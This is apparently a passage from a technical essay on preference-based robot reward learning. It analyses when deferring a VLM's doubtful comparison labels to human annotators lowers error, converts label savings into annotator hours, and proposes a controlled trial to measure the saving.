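Suppose a model mislabels a share $e$ of all pairs. The program defers a share $d$ of the pairs, and these contain a fraction $c$ of the model's errors. People mislabel a share $h$ of the pairs they receive. The final error rate is

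$$E = e(1-c) + dh$$

The first term covers the model's errors that nobody reviewed, and the second covers the errors people make themselves.

An $e$ of 20% is realistic for a good VLM on a suitable task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several VLMs on 100 image pairs for each of its robot and video-game tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best overall and was right on more than 70% of pairs in every task. The table applies the formula to 1,000 pairs with $e$ = 20% and $d$ = 30%, so the model gets 200 pairs wrong and people receive 300.

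| How the program picks the 300 pairs | Human error rate on them | Model errors left | Human errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 140 | 30 | 17% |
| With a signal that catches 70% of errors | 10% | 60 | 30 | 9% |
| With the same signal | 30% | 60 | 90 | 15% |

A random 30% of the pairs contains 30% of the errors on average, so $c = d$ in the first row. The last row is there because doubtful pairs are often close calls that people also find hard.

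Deferral lowers the error rate when $E < e$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{ec}{d} > h$$

The left side is the model's error rate on the deferred pairs, so deferral helps only if that rate is higher than the human error rate on the same pairs. In the example, the model is wrong on 140 of the 300 pairs that the signal selects, so deferral helps if people get fewer than 47% of them wrong.

Beating random deferral is harder than beating no deferral. If people err on 10% of random pairs, random deferral leaves 17% of the labels wrong. The signal does worse than that once people err on more than 37% of the pairs it selects. Between 37% and 47%, deferring the selected pairs still improves the labels, but less than deferring random pairs would.

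Discarding the 300 selected pairs would take no human time and leave 700 labels, 60 of them wrong (8.6%). Deferring those pairs to people who mislabel 30% of them would instead add 210 correct labels and 90 wrong ones. These extra labels may or may not help the robot.

A small increase in label error can sharply reduce a robot's success rate. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot to press a button using a rough reward based on distances, which a second network learned to correct from comparison labels. The robot succeeded 99% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 46% of the time when 15% were wrong. The success rate of MRN, which had no rough reward, fell from 16% to 2%. For these methods, the difference between the 9% and 15% error rates in the table could determine whether the robot learns the task. RL-SaLLM-F,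 however, learned several tasks with about 30% of its labels wrong.

More accurate reward models don't always produce better robot policies. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of training reward models on 12 simulated tasks. Some models predicted the labels markedly better than others, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well. Showing that a lower label error saves human effort therefore requires training a robot on the labels.

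### What the published savings count

ROVED's reported savings of 50% to 80% are reductions in the number of labels relative to PEBBLE. To set the label budgets, Ghosh and colleagues ran PEBBLE with between 1,000 and 30,000 labels and looked for the smallest number at which it succeeded more than half the time. That standard is modest, and the results don't show how many labels either method would need for a robot to open a drawer 95% of the time.

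The main comparison also shows PEBBLE at only two budgets per task. On the drawer task, if PEBBLE would have done as well with 15,000 labels as with 25,000, ROVED's use of 5,000 would save 67% of the labels instead of 80%.

PEBBLE is also older than SURF and MRN, which Ghosh and colleagues ran only at ROVED's small budget. ROVED beat both at that budget, but this doesn't show how many more labels SURF or MRN would need to match it. If SURF could match ROVED on the drawer task with 10,000 labels, ROVED's saving over SURF would be 50%.

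People also have to provide labels to start and calibrate a system. No routing rule can reduce ROVED's 250 starting labels. UPS's low intervention rates don't count the 80 calibration cases that a person has to mark for each task, and mark again after the policy changes. Those 80 cases would add little work per use over thousands of uses, but Yuan and colleagues tested each task only 40 times.

Other papers often count labels too. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its method made between 670 and about 13,500 human comparisons unnecessary. One exception is *ARM* (2026), which timed five annotators as they labeled recordings of long manipulation tasks. They labeled 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when they had to mark exactly where each subtask began and ended, and 250 when they only chose among three labels for progress. Changing the question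 cut the time per sample from nearly five minutes to under two, without reducing the number of labels.

### From labels to hours

The five people in DAPPER's human test took about 7 seconds per answer. The interface in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), where people chose signals for a robot to use, was slower, averaging 27 seconds per query. The table converts ROVED's label counts into human time at both speeds.

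| | Labels | Hours at 7 seconds | Hours at 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, PEBBLE | 25,000 | 49 | 188 |
| Open a drawer, ROVED | 5,000 | 10 | 38 |
| Open a drawer, ROVED after learning a related task | 2,500 | 5 | 19 |
| Close a door, PEBBLE | 2,000 | 4 | 15 |
| Close a door, ROVED | 1,000 | 2 | 8 |

At 7 seconds per label, ROVED saves a working week on the drawer task and two hours on the door task. Two hours may be less than it takes to set up the embedding model.

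The conversion assumes that every label takes equally long, which is unlikely if a scheme sends people the hard pairs. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), an economics study, calls it a standard result that people take longer to choose between more similar options. Its own participants were slowest when a model of their choices predicted they would be indifferent.

A common explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to justify reading the strength of a preference from response times. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, at $+a$ for one option and $-a$ for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate $v$, which is higher when the options differ more. With the noise scaled to 1, the average decision time is

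$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

When $av = 2$, the person picks the better option 98% of the time and takes $0.48a^2$ on average to decide. As the difference shrinks to zero, the decision time rises to $a^2$, so a toss-up takes about twice as long to decide as an easy pair. The total time rises by a smaller factor, because watching the clips takes the same time either way.

Answers that produce no label also increase the human time needed per label. On the closest pairs in DAPPER's test, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. Even if each answer still takes 7 seconds, a usable label takes an average of 17.5 seconds, 2.5 times as long as on pairs that everyone can judge.

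If a scheme reduces the number of usable labels by a share $s$, and each remaining label takes $r$ times as long as before, the share of time saved is

$$1 - (1-s)\,r$$

With $r = 2.5$, an 80% saving in labels becomes a 50% saving in time, and a 50% saving in labels becomes a 25% increase in time. This value of $r$ is close to a worst case because it compares the hardest pairs with the easiest. For ROVED, $r$ could even be below 1, since the reward model predicts a clear difference within each disputed pair, but no one has timed people labeling these pairs.

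People also have to be available when the questions arrive. ROVED sends up to 32 pairs every 3,000 robot steps, which is less than four minutes of work at 7 seconds per pair. If the person can't do anything else useful while the robot trains, the waiting time should also count as human effort.

### What changes with real people

Two recent robot-learning studies replaced scripted teachers with people. Neither tested deferral, but they give some idea of how closely savings measured with a scripted teacher would match savings with a human one.

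*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOTP, which starts with ten labeled pairs of clips. VOTP uses a pretrained video model to measure how similar the clips in new pairs are to the labeled ones, and labels thousands more pairs based on these similarities. The robot then learns from existing recordings. Four people with no robotics background labeled the pairs for the arm tasks, and the human labels for the hopping and walking robots came from an earlier dataset.

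| Task | Scripted teacher | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay data | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

(The first three rows are normalized scores and the next four are success rates in percent, so the average mixes two scales.)

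The whole drop in the average comes from the walker task. Across the other five tasks, human labels gave slightly better results than the script's labels. With only ten labels, one or two unusual answers could explain the walker result.

A robot can also succeed at these tasks with poor labels, because it learns from recordings and can copy the behavior they show. With every reward set to zero, the same learning algorithm still opened the drawer 61% of the time and scored 100.7 with the walker on the medium-expert data. The human labels on that walker task therefore seem to have been worse than no reward at all, and we can infer little about label quality from the steady drawer result. Scripted labels aren't always better than human ones, either. On another hopper dataset, Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main experiments because even large numbers of scripted labels didn't work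 for the methods they compared.

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers label 400 queries, 20 at a time, as a simulated robot learned to open a window. The robot that started with a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than one trained with PEBBLE. At 7 seconds per answer, 400 queries take about 47 minutes, which is a realistic amount of time to ask of someone.

However, the volunteers had unusual help, because the screen showed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference". If this was the simulator's true reward, a volunteer could have matched the scripted teacher's answers by picking the larger number. The instructions also discouraged ties, so we can't tell from the study how often people would have declined to answer. Nor can we tell how much switching to people hurt performance, because no scripted teacher was tested on the same task.

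Zhou and Biyik compared choosing queries by information gain with drawing them at random. Choosing by information gain helped all five of their methods predict preferences when the labels were scripted, but helped none of them when the labels came from a crowd of real people. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. ROVED's advantage over random choice might shrink in the same way, because it also uses a reward model's predictions to decide what people see. However, ROVED chooses which of a VLM's labels to check, which isn't the same as choosing queries for a reward model.

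### A human label is not the truth

The formula treats $h$ as an error rate, which assumes that each pair has a right answer. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), ten people who knew the racing game compared computer-controlled drivers, judging which was better at winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. At least two people labeled each pair, and they agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with the people 74.1% of the time when it had both the video and a numerical record of the driving, and 63.0% of the time with the video alone.

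If every pair had a right answer and two people erred independently at the same rate $h$, they would agree with probability $(1-h)^2 + h^2$. Agreement of 78.5% then implies that each person is wrong about 12% of the time. GPT-4.1 disagreed with people on 26% of pairs, but by the same reasoning it would be wrong on about 18%, because scoring a model against one person's labels counts that person's mistakes as the model's.

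With these estimates, deferring a random 30% of the pairs would lower the error rate only from about 18% to 16%. The model is nearly as accurate as the people, so almost all the benefit of deferral would have to come from how well the routing signal selects pairs to defer.

It may also be wrong to assume that each query has a right answer. One person may prefer a fast driver that sometimes bumps other cars, and another a slower one that avoids collisions. More careful labeling wouldn't settle that disagreement. A robot meant for one user should learn from that user's answers, and pooling labels from several people could teach it a compromise that no one wants.

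### A trial that would measure the saving

Measuring the saving directly would require real annotators, equal time budgets and random deferral as the control. Each training run might get one hour of an annotator's time, including the time spent on starting labels, calibration labels and "can't decide" answers. At 7 seconds per answer, an annotator could give about 510 answers in that hour. A scheme that needs 250 labels to start would use nearly half of them before routing began.

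One group of runs would use the routing signal to choose which pairs go to the annotator, and a control group would choose them at random. Everything else would stay the same, including the VLM, the training of the labeler and the filter for bad labels. ROVED's own test against random selection removed that filter. A third group would discard doubtful pairs and use no human time, to show whether the annotator's hour was worthwhile at all.

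The annotators should not be the researchers, and they shouldn't know which group a run belongs to. *FARPLS* (2024), a study of labeling software, is a useful model for the measurements. Its participants labeled 115 pairs of robot pick-and-place movements, and the study recorded their consistency and labeling time, excluding video loading. A deferral trial could also have three other people each label 100 deferred pairs and 100 random ones. At 7 seconds per pair, this would take 70 minutes in total and show whether the deferred pairs are harder and slower for people to label.

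The main result would be how well the trained robots do the task, since label accuracy is hard to define and doesn't reliably predict performance. Repeating the trial with 30 minutes and two hours of human time per run would show how much time routing saves. If routed runs reached 70% success with one hour and random runs needed two, routing would have halved the time.

The trial would need more runs than robot-learning papers usually report. Success rates in the RIME experiments had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, a trial needs about 50 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. The field's usual five runs per group can reliably detect only differences of about 50 points or more.

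Fifty runs in each of the two groups that use human annotators would take 100 hours of annotation. At the \$6 to \$12 an hour implied by PRIMT's cost estimates, this would cost \$600 to \$1,200. Even at \$30 an hour, it would cost \$3,000.
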